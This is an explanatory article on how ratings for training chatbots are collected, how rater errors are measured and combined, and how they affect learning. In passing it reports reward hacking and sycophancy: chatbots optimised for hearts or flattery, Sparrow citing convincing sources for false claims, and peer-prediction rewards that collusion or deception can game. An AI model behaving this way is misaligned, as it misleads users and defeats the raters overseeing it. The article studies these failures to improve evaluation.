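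The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts, but it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues then trained chatbots on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than a version with no weight on hearts, but its helpfulness and safety scores were lower. The researchers warn that too much weight on hearts can lead a chatbot to keep ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

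*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used what users did after each message from BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot, as feedback. A language model judged 17 percent of the chatbot's replies controversial at baseline. Selecting the replies that users were most likely to answer raised that share to 24.5 percent, while selecting for joyful answers lowered it to 8.5 percent. None of these signals shows whether a reply was true, and some barely show whether the user was pleased. A long answer, for example, might be a story or, as Pang and colleagues point out, a tirade.

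User feedback mainly measures satisfaction. If users prefer warm or flattering replies, as they seem to have done before OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025, the resulting errors are predictable.

### What they judge

Asking for one verdict on the whole reply is quickest, but a rater can easily overlook one false claim in a long reply, and the verdict doesn't show which claim was wrong. Jain and colleagues had people judge one sentence at a time because it was easier to get reliable reference verdicts for single sentences.

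Judging claims separately takes more ratings, and developers then have to combine the verdicts into a reward. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a reply with one false claim out of ten gets a reward of 0.9. The chatbot can raise this to 0.95 by adding ten trivial true claims.

Raters can also check a reply against one rule at a time. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used this method for Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater talked to Sparrow, tried to make it break a particular rule, and then said whether it had.

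To test whether specific rules helped, people re-rated 1,078 conversations with Sparrow against both the specific harm rules and one general rule against harmful statements. Two people applied each rule to each conversation, and nobody applied more than five rules to the same conversation, to avoid fatigue. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, raters reached 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any of the specific harm rules, but only 0.37 on the general rule.

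Specific rules also produced a better reward model. Glaese and colleagues trained one model to predict violations of each rule from the conversation and the rule's wording, and another to predict only whether a conversation broke any rule. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the rule-by-rule model would rank them correctly 85 percent of the time and the other model 77 percent.

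Narrow rules reduce errors caused by raters interpreting a vague instruction differently. They don't help when raters lack knowledge, and they miss problems that the designers didn't foresee. When people tried to make the chatbot break the general rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. Sparrow's rules on correctness had a similar gap. They banned obvious falsehoods, conspiracy theories and claims to have acted in the real world, but a plausible wrong date wouldn't break any of them.

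### Yes or no, grades and comparisons

A yes-or-no verdict converts directly into a reward of 1 or 0, but raters have to call a partly correct reply either right or wrong. A graded scale lets them answer "mostly true", but someone else then has to decide which grades count as correct. That decision affects the reported accuracy. When some of Sparrow's developers checked its factual claims themselves, they rated 63 percent of its replies "true" and 82 percent at least "mostly true".

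Comparisons avoid this problem, since the rater only has to choose the better of two replies. A strict rater and a lenient one may disagree about whether a reply is good enough but still rank two replies the same way. But Sparrow's raters agreed on the best of three replies only 67 percent of the time, even though they had all completed a tutorial and passed comprehension checks.

Comparisons have a more serious drawback for correctness, because they can reward wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to "How many moons does Mars have?", "three" and "twelve". The right answer is two. With yes-or-no ratings, both answers get 0, so training favors neither. In a comparison, a careful rater picks "three" because it is closer, and training makes "three" more probable.

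The usual reward model for comparisons gives replies A and B the scores r(A) and r(B) and predicts that raters prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The ratings determine only the difference between scores. Scores of 1 and −1 fit the ratings exactly as well as 101 and 99, so the ratings don't show how high a score must be for a reply to be correct. If the reply "two" wins its other comparisons, it will get the highest score. The danger is greatest on hard questions, where the chatbot seldom produces the right answer and raters mostly compare wrong ones. Similarly, Kamoi and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because rankings are useful for comparing whole chatbots but unsuitable for finding wrong replies.

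Sparrow's raters could press a button marked "All completions are low quality". The researchers then trained the reward model as if the rater had chosen an imaginary extra reply with a fixed score of 0, which was also the average reward. If the real replies have scores of 1 and 0, the model gives the imaginary one a probability of

1 / (1 + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.21

Training increases this probability by lowering the scores of the real responses. When those scores are −2 and −3, the probability is about 0.84. The button therefore gives the scale a rough zero point, though a response can be low quality without being wrong.

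### Time and the rater's state

Giving raters more time reduces independent errors, such as misreadings, but wage costs rise in proportion. In Jain and colleagues' first round, workers spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each sentence. In a later round, the average was about 4.6 minutes, and the accuracy of unassisted workers rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The researchers credit practice, but the extra time may also have helped. Saunders and colleagues had people check summaries with no time limit and found that time alone is not enough.

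Long sessions may also cause errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could change what raters prefer, for instance by leading them to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

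Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate why such a shift would not average out. Suppose raters make 20 percent of their ratings in an altered state that raises the chance they prefer a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points. The average preference then rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, however many ratings the developer collects. Shared conditions also make the average less certain. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

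These numbers are invented for illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not collect ratings or measure changes in raters. The evidence they cite for strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material.

The proposal consists of a hypothesis, five predictions and an audit plan. The audit would give chatbots 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and strongly the replies validate the user's feelings. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of an open model called Tulu 3. It would test whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether raters' moods had any effect. Testing for that effect would require rater records or a controlled experiment.

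A developer with its own raters can use records it already has to check whether approval changes during a session. It can also shuffle the items so that raters aren't always tired when they reach the same topic. Spreading hidden check items evenly through the session would show whether accuracy changes as well.

### Sources beside the answer

Raters make fewer errors from ignorance when they can see evidence. Sparrow could search the web, and raters saw its answer next to the passage it had used, which could be up to 500 characters long. When someone asked for the tallest building in the European Union, Sparrow named the Varso Tower in Warsaw and quoted a Wikipedia sentence giving the tower's height and rank. A rater can check an answer against such a quotation in seconds.

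For each answer with a source, raters said whether the answer was plausible (reasonable, on topic and possibly true) and whether the quotation supported it. They could choose "yes", "no" or "not sure". The best version of Sparrow gave a source for 84 percent of the answers that needed one, and raters found 78 percent of those sourced answers both plausible and supported.

Glaese and colleagues stress that such answers are "not necessarily factually correct". Raters only had to compare the answer with one short passage, which might be wrong, out of date or misleading out of context. A true answer can also fail if the passage leaves out the crucial fact.

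The developers' own check, which included outside sources, came closer to measuring truth. They rated 82 percent of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true in 100 conversations, compared with 63 percent in 100 conversations with an untrained version that couldn't search. The 82 percent and the 78 percent for supported answers come from different conversations and different questions, so the higher figure doesn't mean that raters were too strict.

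Requiring more sources helps, but some false claims still pass. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn looked for false claims that would pass step-by-step checking procedures. The strictest procedure required several reputable sources and another that the rater had found independently. "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" still passed, with apparent support from encyclopedias, a news article and books by academics. This is a persistent error because anyone who follows the procedure faithfully could approve the claim.

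Training can make the problem worse, because a chatbot rewarded for citing sources that support its answers can earn the reward by finding a source that agrees with a false answer. Glaese and colleagues report that Sparrow often found convincing search results for its medical and financial claims, and suggest that this is one reason training did not stop it from giving medical advice.

### Help from AI

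An AI assistant can help raters by finding evidence faster than a person can, and also by giving its own verdict. Jain and colleagues tested these two kinds of help separately on 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. When crowd workers saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 61.5 percent without this evidence and 64.0 percent with it, a difference that could be chance.

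Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, raising accuracy to as much as 86 percent. But when the AI was wrong, workers did significantly worse than without help, and there was no clear gain overall. In the later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and a display with the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that people resist wrong suggestions from an AI when checking them takes little effort. The questions where people did so tended to involve looking up a fact or solving a structured logic puzzle. The suggestions drew people's attention to the relevant part of the text, where they could check the answer themselves.

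Dong and colleagues tested whether experts notice an assistant's mistakes. Their 12 experts first scored 12 teaching videos alone, on ten qualities from factual accuracy to pacing, using a scale of 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that the team had altered some of its scores by at least two points.

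After the researchers removed unsuitable cases, 26 planted errors remained. An expert caught an error if they disagreed with the altered score. On average, each expert caught about 11 errors, or 44 percent. The experts caught 51 percent of the scores that were too high and 40 percent of those that were too low. They caught 55 percent of the four-point errors but only 29 percent of the two-point ones. They also disagreed with 10 percent of the AI scores that were about right.

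If people only had to approve or reject an AI's verdicts, more than half of errors like these would get through. The errors did much less damage in this study because the experts had already recorded their own scores. They revised about a fifth of their scores on the items with planted errors, and only 17 percent of those revisions, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings, moved towards the false score.

On items without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. This may overstate the benefit, because no group rated the videos twice without AI and the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. When error was measured against the experts' own initial consensus, it fell by only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

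The experts also agreed more with each other after seeing the AI's scores, which helps only if the AI is right. If raters all see the same wrong verdict, they may make the same mistake, and a majority vote will not correct it. It is safer to show raters quotations first and the AI's verdict only after they have given their own.

Another option is to divide the work between people and an AI. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when it was confident and gave the other 15 percent of sentences to people, with quotations to help them. This method was 91.3 percent accurate, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone.

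### When a rater cannot tell

A rater who has to choose between "correct" and "wrong" will sometimes guess. Suppose 100 people each rate a wrong reply on a specialised subject. Sixty can tell that it is wrong, and the other 40 guess at random. About 20 of those 40 approve it, so the false positive rate, e0, is about 0.20. If the 40 choose "cannot assess" instead, the remaining 60 ratings contain no errors.

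Offering this option loses 40 ratings, and probably more if raters use it to avoid work. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" but asked workers to avoid it if they could, and counted each use as an error when measuring accuracy.

Developers must also decide how a "cannot assess" rating affects the reward. Glaese and colleagues discarded "unsure" ratings when they trained their model to predict rule violations. This keeps guesses out of the data, but it also removes many of the hardest cases. Giving "cannot assess" a reward of 0 would penalise true replies that are hard to check. A reward of 0.5 would encourage the chatbot to write something nobody can check whenever it has less than an even chance of approval. It is best to send these items to someone who knows more.

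### A sample rating form

The form below is for a factual reply. Raters complete it for each claim, except for the question about the whole reply.

| Field | What the rater sees or enters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | The full text, with one claim highlighted | The rater can judge the claim in context, and the developer learns which claim is wrong |
| Sources | The chatbot's quotations, with links, and a search box | Quotations save time, and the search box lets the rater look beyond the chatbot's choice |
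| Does the quotation support the claim? | Yes, no or not sure | A separate question keeps support from standing in for truth |
| Is the claim true? | True, false or cannot assess | This verdict determines the reward for correctness, and the third option reduces guessing |
| Basis for the verdict | A link to an independent source and one sentence of explanation | Guessing becomes harder, and a second rater can check the reasoning |
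| Reason for "cannot assess" | Needs a specialist, no reliable source or unclear claim | The developer knows whether to find another rater or drop the item |
| Does the reply answer the question? | Yes, partly or no, once per reply | A reply can be true but irrelevant |
| AI verdict | Visible only after the rater has answered; the rater may then revise | The developer keeps both verdicts and can see whether the AI helped or misled |
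| Automatic record | Rater's code, time spent and position in the session | The developer can look for haste and for changes during a session |

At 4.6 minutes per claim, three people would need a total of about 70 minutes to rate a reply with five claims. A developer could use the full form for a sample of replies and ask only whether each claim is true for the rest. The sample would show how many errors the shorter form misses.

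## Measuring rater error and combining ratings

Even with a good form, some ratings will be wrong. To estimate how many, developers can compare raters with each other or test them on replies whose correctness they already know. Comparing raters is easier because nobody needs to know which replies are correct, but it can miss errors that raters share.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose two raters are each right about 80 percent of replies, and their errors are independent. They are both right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. With only two possible verdicts, they agree in both cases, so their agreement is 68 percent. For two raters with accuracy a, the agreement A is

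A = a² + (1 − a)²

and if they do better than chance, their accuracy is

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73 percent agreement among raters who compared replies in an early RLHF project. If they had agreed that often on verdicts of "correct" and "wrong", the formula would put their accuracy at about 84 percent.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and symmetric, where symmetric means that raters approve a wrong reply as often as they reject a correct one. Without independence, 73 percent agreement is compatible with a wide range of accuracies. Two equally accurate raters who agree on 73 percent of replies disagree on the other 27 percent, and each is right about half of those. Each rater's accuracy is therefore 13.5 percent plus the share of replies that both judge correctly, which could be from 0 to 73 percent. If both are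 wrong about the same 20 percent of replies, their accuracy is only 66.5 percent.

Lopsided habits can also inflate agreement. Two lazy raters who each approve 95 percent of replies at random will agree 90.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (A − A_c) / (1 − A_c)

Here A_c is the agreement the raters would reach if they kept their usual approval rates but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two lazy raters. Two raters from the earlier example, with e0 = 0.25 and e1 = 0.10, approve 64 percent of replies when 60 percent are correct. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74.2 percent of replies, compared with 53.9 percent by chance, so kappa is 0.44.

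Kappa depends on the share of replies that are correct as well as on the raters. If the chatbot improves until 95 percent of its replies are correct, the same two raters get a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa can therefore fall during training even if the raters are as careful as before.

Kappa also cannot detect shared errors. Two raters who follow a list that wrongly says people use 10 percent of their brains will always agree on that question, and their agreement raises kappa.

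### Hidden check items

A developer can measure accuracy directly by mixing in replies of known correctness, unannounced, and counting the mistakes. Wrong replies give an estimate of e0 and correct replies an estimate of e1, so the developer needs some of each. Suppose a rater approves 10 of 50 wrong check replies and rejects 5 of 50 correct ones. The estimates are e0 = 0.20 and e1 = 0.10. With n wrong check replies, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for e0 is

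e0 ± 1.96 · √(e0(1 − e0)/n)

Here the interval is 0.20 ± 0.11, or 9 to 31 percent. Halving its width would take 200 wrong check replies. Pooling results from 20 such raters would narrow the interval for their average to about ±0.025, but the average can hide a very bad rater. The formula fails for a rater who makes no mistakes, because it gives an interval of zero width. After 50 items without a mistake, that rater's true error rate could still be almost 6 percent.

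These estimates apply only to replies that resemble the check items. Developers tend to choose items whose answers they are sure of, and raters may find those easier too. If a "known" answer is wrong, raters who answer correctly are marked wrong. With accurate estimates, a developer can correct rewards during training and measured accuracy afterwards.

Companies can also use check items to set raters' pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the rater's measured quality. Under either scheme, the company does worse than if it could observe quality directly. With n checked ratings, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for rising pay. Going from 25 to 100 checks would cut it to about 42 percent of its former size with a bonus and to 25 percent with rising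 pay. The result assumes raters can choose any level of effort. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a bonus does best when raters choose among a few fixed levels.

Personal preferences have no known answers, so Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. In their model, a rater judges some items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful verdicts never change, a rater who is careful on 80 percent of items will repeat an earlier verdict 82 percent of the time. This check can expose carelessness but not false beliefs, because a rater who believes the 10 percent myth would be perfectly consistent.

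### DeepFact: experts and revisable answers

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used hidden check items to test how well specialists verify long, AI-written research reports. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each wrote six research questions on subjects they had published on, and AI systems wrote the reports. The specialists then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They knew that the work contained hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

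The specialists judged 621 claims, including 143 check claims. The researchers made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report, for instance by reversing cause and effect or crediting a finding to the wrong source. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the check claims correctly.

In three further rounds, AI agents checked the claims. An agent that disagreed with a stored label had to give evidence to the specialist, who changed the label if the agent's case seemed stronger. The agents improved from round to round.

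| Round | Challenger | Check claims labelled correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

In the first of these challenges, the specialists did not simply defer to the agent. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report imply that the agent judged 104 check claims correctly, or 73 percent. The specialists had been wrong about 40 of those and corrected 32. On another 23 claims, the specialists had been right and the agent was wrong, and they kept their answers on 19. On 16 more, both were wrong, and the specialists corrected none.

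Reviewing every dispute may not be necessary. When Huang and colleagues replayed the process with a random three quarters of disputes reviewed, accuracy still reached 89.5 percent. With a quarter reviewed, it reached 76.2 percent.

The 60.8 percent figure mostly measures how often specialists miss planted errors, because these made up 84 percent of the check claims. Someone who rejected every check claim would have scored 84 percent. When the ordinary claims are combined with the supported check claims, only 27 percent are unsupported. If all 56 of the specialists' mistakes were approvals of planted errors, and natural errors are equally hard to spot, the specialists would have judged 87 percent of the claims in that combined set correctly.

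Specialists reached the 90.9 percent accuracy with AI help, after reviewing the same claims several times. No comparison group reviewed the claims again without the AI, so some of the gain may come from rereading. The sample was also small, since 15 reports at three per person implies five specialists. The claims seem sound, since the specialists confirmed 99.3 percent of the check verdicts after learning how the researchers had made them.

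Revising labels can remove persistent errors, but the labels may drift towards the biases of the software that proposes changes. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever updates exceed 5 percent of the labels.

They also found signs of error in older, fixed reference sets. On one of these, SciFact, their checker's accuracy rose from 84.6 to an estimated 94.7 percent after they reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the stored labels. But reviewing disagreements alone can only raise the score, because it misses wrong labels that the checker matched.

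### From several ratings to one reward

If two of three raters approve a reply, the mean rating is 0.67 and the majority verdict is 1. The mean preserves the disagreement, but with many raters it approaches their approval rate rather than the correct label. With e0 = 0.25 and e1 = 0.10, the mean approaches 0.25 for a wrong reply and 0.90 for a correct one. The majority verdict approaches 0 and 1, respectively, if raters err independently, with probability e0 on every wrong reply and e1 on every correct one.

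Three independent raters who are each right 80 percent of the time reach a correct majority with probability

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

A simple majority wastes information when some raters are much better than others. If three raters have accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 percent, their majority is right only 79.2 percent of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. A developer who knows the accuracies can weight each vote by the log-odds of the rater being right:

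weight = log(a / (1 − a))

The weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best rater outvotes the other two. Six raters with 60 percent accuracy would be needed to outvote the best one. If correct and wrong replies are equally common and the raters' errors are independent, the weighted sum also gives the probability that a reply is correct, which can serve as the reward. When the best rater approves and the other two reject, the sum is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 ≈ 1.39, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.39), or 80 percent.

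### The Dawid-Skene method

Setting the weights requires knowing the raters' accuracies, and there may be too few check items to measure them. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together, using only the ratings. They developed it for medical records, where doctors might disagree about a fact such as whether a patient smoked.

Suppose raters A, B and C judge 11 replies, with 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong".

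| Ratings by A, B, C | Number of replies | Majority verdict | Probability correct after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Correct | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Correct | 0.84 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | Correct | 0.84 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Wrong | 0.64 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | Wrong | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | Wrong | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The calculation starts by treating the majority verdicts as true, which makes five replies correct and six wrong. It then estimates each rater's error rates. A approved all five correct replies and one of the six wrong ones, so A has e1 = 0 and e0 = 1/6. B rejected two of the five correct replies and approved two of the six wrong ones, so B has e1 = 2/5 and e0 = 1/3. C has the same rates as B.

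Next, it uses these rates to judge the replies again. Consider the reply that only A approved. Before any ratings, the odds that a reply is correct are 5 to 6. Each rating multiplies the odds by how much more often that rater gives it to correct replies than to wrong ones. A's approval multiplies them by 1 ÷ 1/6 = 6, and the rejections by B and C each multiply them by 2/5 ÷ 2/3 = 0.6. The result is

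5/6 × 6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8

or a probability of 1.8/2.8 = 0.64. The majority had called the reply wrong, but the calculation now favours "correct" because A has been the more reliable rater. The next pass estimates the error rates from these probabilities instead of the majority verdicts, and raises the reply's probability to 0.74. The passes continue until the numbers stop changing.

In practice, eleven replies are far too few to measure a rater's error. The table contains zeros because A has not yet rejected a reply that the majority approved, so the calculation treats A's rejections as always correct. Adding a few imaginary mistakes to each rater's record prevents this.

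Bob Carpenter explains in a comment below *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* that the method can adjust for a rater's bias, whereas a voting system can only give that rater less weight. For a lenient rater with e0 = 0.50 and e1 = 0.05, an approval is weak evidence that multiplies the odds by only 1.9, but a rare rejection is strong evidence that divides them by 10.

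The method assumes that most raters do better than chance. If most were usually wrong, it would produce reversed labels. It also assumes that raters make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. If B and C had both learned the same myth, their agreement would count as evidence that both were accurate.

The method has many more error rates to estimate when ratings are grades, with 20 per rater on a five-point scale compared with two for yes-or-no verdicts. This may be why the method needed several times as many items as a simpler statistical model to reach the same accuracy in *AGORA* (2026), which combines grades from AI judges.

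### The ceiling set by shared errors

Now suppose the same 10 percent of replies fool every rater. Each rater is still right 80 percent of the time overall, and the raters' errors on the other replies are independent.

| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, all errors independent | Majority accuracy, all fooled by the same 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
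| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

If every rater gives the same wrong verdict on 10 percent of replies, accuracy can't exceed 90 percent, no matter how many raters the developer adds or how their ratings are weighted. The crowd workers who checked Gemini's sentences may have been near such a limit, because their majority vote was much less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem in AI judges, which developers often use in place of people. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

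effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Even an unlimited supply of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

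More sophisticated voting rules hardly helped. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0 to 72.2 percent, and the Dawid-Skene method lowered it to 70.7. On another set, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent, but the best single judge reached 91.2.

People did better by the same measure, with ten human labels worth about 4 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli drew those labels from the same pool of people that supplied the answer key. An error most of them shared would have counted as correct, so the true figure for people may be lower.

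Agreement can still be good evidence in some subjects. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but it was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions. Four of those six errors came from a shared convention or assumption. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve truthfulness on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer.

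### More ratings or more replies

A developer with money for 3,000 ratings could have 3,000 replies rated once each or 1,000 replies rated three times each. Rating more replies gives a more precise estimate of average approval, because a second rating of the same reply adds less information than a rating of a new one. With the raters from the earlier example, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points with 3,000 replies and 1.2 with 1,000.

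The same usually holds for training a reward model, which can average out independent errors across similar replies. Shen and colleagues tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of their training data, and concluded that reward models held up until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were reversed. At 30 percent, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. Keeping only 79 percent is a serious loss, since guessing would already be right half the time.

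More data also brings diminishing returns. In the dataset where it helped most, doubling the number of examples raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 percent on average, depending on the model. On a broader test, Shen and colleagues found that more data often didn't help and sometimes hurt.

Repeated ratings are worth buying when a single error would do a lot of damage, as in a test set or when one reply in a group of 64 is the only one rewarded. A developer also needs more than one person to rate some of the replies in order to use Dawid-Skene or kappa. To save money, a developer can get two ratings and pay for a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but takes an average of 2.32 ratings per reply if the raters are independent and 80 percent accurate.

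If raters tend to make the same errors, the money is better spent on different raters or better evidence. Even a second specialist may add little. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers from a slightly different field often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

### Peer prediction

When no correct answers are known, a developer might pay raters for agreeing with each other, but this can penalize honest ratings. Suppose raters with e0 = 0.25 and e1 = 0.10 judge a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time. A rater who thinks a reply is wrong should still expect about a 60 percent chance that a second rater will approve it, because most replies are correct and the first rater may be mistaken. If pay depends on agreement, the first rater can expect to earn more by approving the reply.

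Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, removes this incentive. It pays for how well a rating predicts another person's rating. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) gives personal preferences as an example of reports that it suits, since nobody can check them against a true answer. One version of the score is

score = log P(peer's rating | own rating) − log P(peer's rating)

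With the raters above, a rater earns 0.05 for matching on "correct", earns 0.87 for matching on "wrong" and loses 0.32 for disagreeing. Matching on "wrong" earns more because that verdict is rarer, so agreement on it is less likely to be a coincidence. A rater who thinks the reply is wrong now expects to earn 0.15 by saying so and to lose 0.10 by calling it correct.

This works only if a rater's impression of a reply is related to the peer's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that otherwise a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one. The raters and whoever sets the scores must also have similar beliefs about how common each rating is. The raters must not coordinate, either. If the scores stay fixed and both raters approve everything, each earns 0.05 per reply, while two honest raters average 0.03.

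Even honest raters may be wrong, and peer prediction rewards a sincere misconception if others share it. But it can also help identify someone who knows more than the crowd. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct one is 4, and the official answer was wrong when the question appeared on the SAT in 1982. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but people who say 3 are unlikely to predict that others will say 4.

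In their experiments, a small "expert" model predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another model's answer. The other model's score is how much its answer improves the prediction. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, which restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

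The method was much less reliable outside science and mathematics. The correlation between average scores and accuracy across subjects was 0.80 within mathematics, 0.02 within the humanities, and −0.56 within general knowledge. In one test with four participants, the method rewarded deception when two or more were deceptive, though it was more resistant with a weaker expert. Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an unsolved problem.

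Comparing a rater with peers can also make the rater look less informative than they are. Suppose correct and wrong replies are equally common, and two raters are each 80 percent accurate and make errors independently. Each rating then carries about 0.28 bits of information about the truth but only about 0.10 bits about the other rating. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces peers with repeated runs of the same AI system. The method counts how many runs it takes to reproduce an answer on the same question and on new questions. If the answer returns much sooner on the same question, it carries information about that question. But a program that answered every question with the number of words in it would also score well.

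To make AI judges harder to fool, Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked the judge how much information the responses gave about each other, instead of how good they were. Under deliberate attack, the resulting measures of information separated good responses from bad ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, while other approaches could fall close to chance (0.5).

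Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, directly as a training reward. They wanted to stop a chatbot from changing its answers to suit the user. For each true-or-false question, the chatbot produced 64 replies, each with an answer and a prediction of how people would answer. The main part of the reward was

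log(share of replies giving this answer / share predicted for it)

The predicted share is a geometric mean of the 64 predictions. Suppose 40 percent of the replies are "false" and the prediction in every reply was that 25 percent would be. Each "false" then scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while each "true" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, although "true" is the majority answer. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and without it the training did not reduce sycophancy.

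When a user stated an opinion, the trained chatbot changed 4 percent of its answers, down from 23 percent before training, and its accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent. The training used no answer key, yet it reduced sycophancy about as much as rewarding correct answers did. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version of the chatbot once.

In two of Mytsyk and colleagues' training runs, the chatbot ended up always giving the same answer, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. The reward is also the same for a chatbot that reports what it believes and one that always reports the opposite, so they rely on the chatbot starting out mostly truthful. Their theory concerns the chatbot's own beliefs, so the reward favours stating them even when they are false.

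## What rating errors do to learning

A developer needs to know how rating errors affect a chatbot trained on the ratings, as well as how often they occur. If the errors are independent, a short calculation shows much of their effect.

### The expected rating

Let y be 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Raters approve a correct reply with probability 1 − e1 and a wrong one with probability e0, so

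expected rating = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1) · y

With e0 = 0.25 and e1 = 0.10, a wrong reply gets an average reward of 0.25 and a correct one gets 0.90. The difference is 0.65, compared with 1 under perfect ratings. The e0 term raises every average reward equally, so, like a baseline, it doesn't change the average training step. The average step is therefore 1 − e0 − e1 times what it would be with perfect ratings. For a toy chatbot that knows one correct and one wrong reply, the average step falls from 0.24α to 0.156α but still makes the correct reply more probable.

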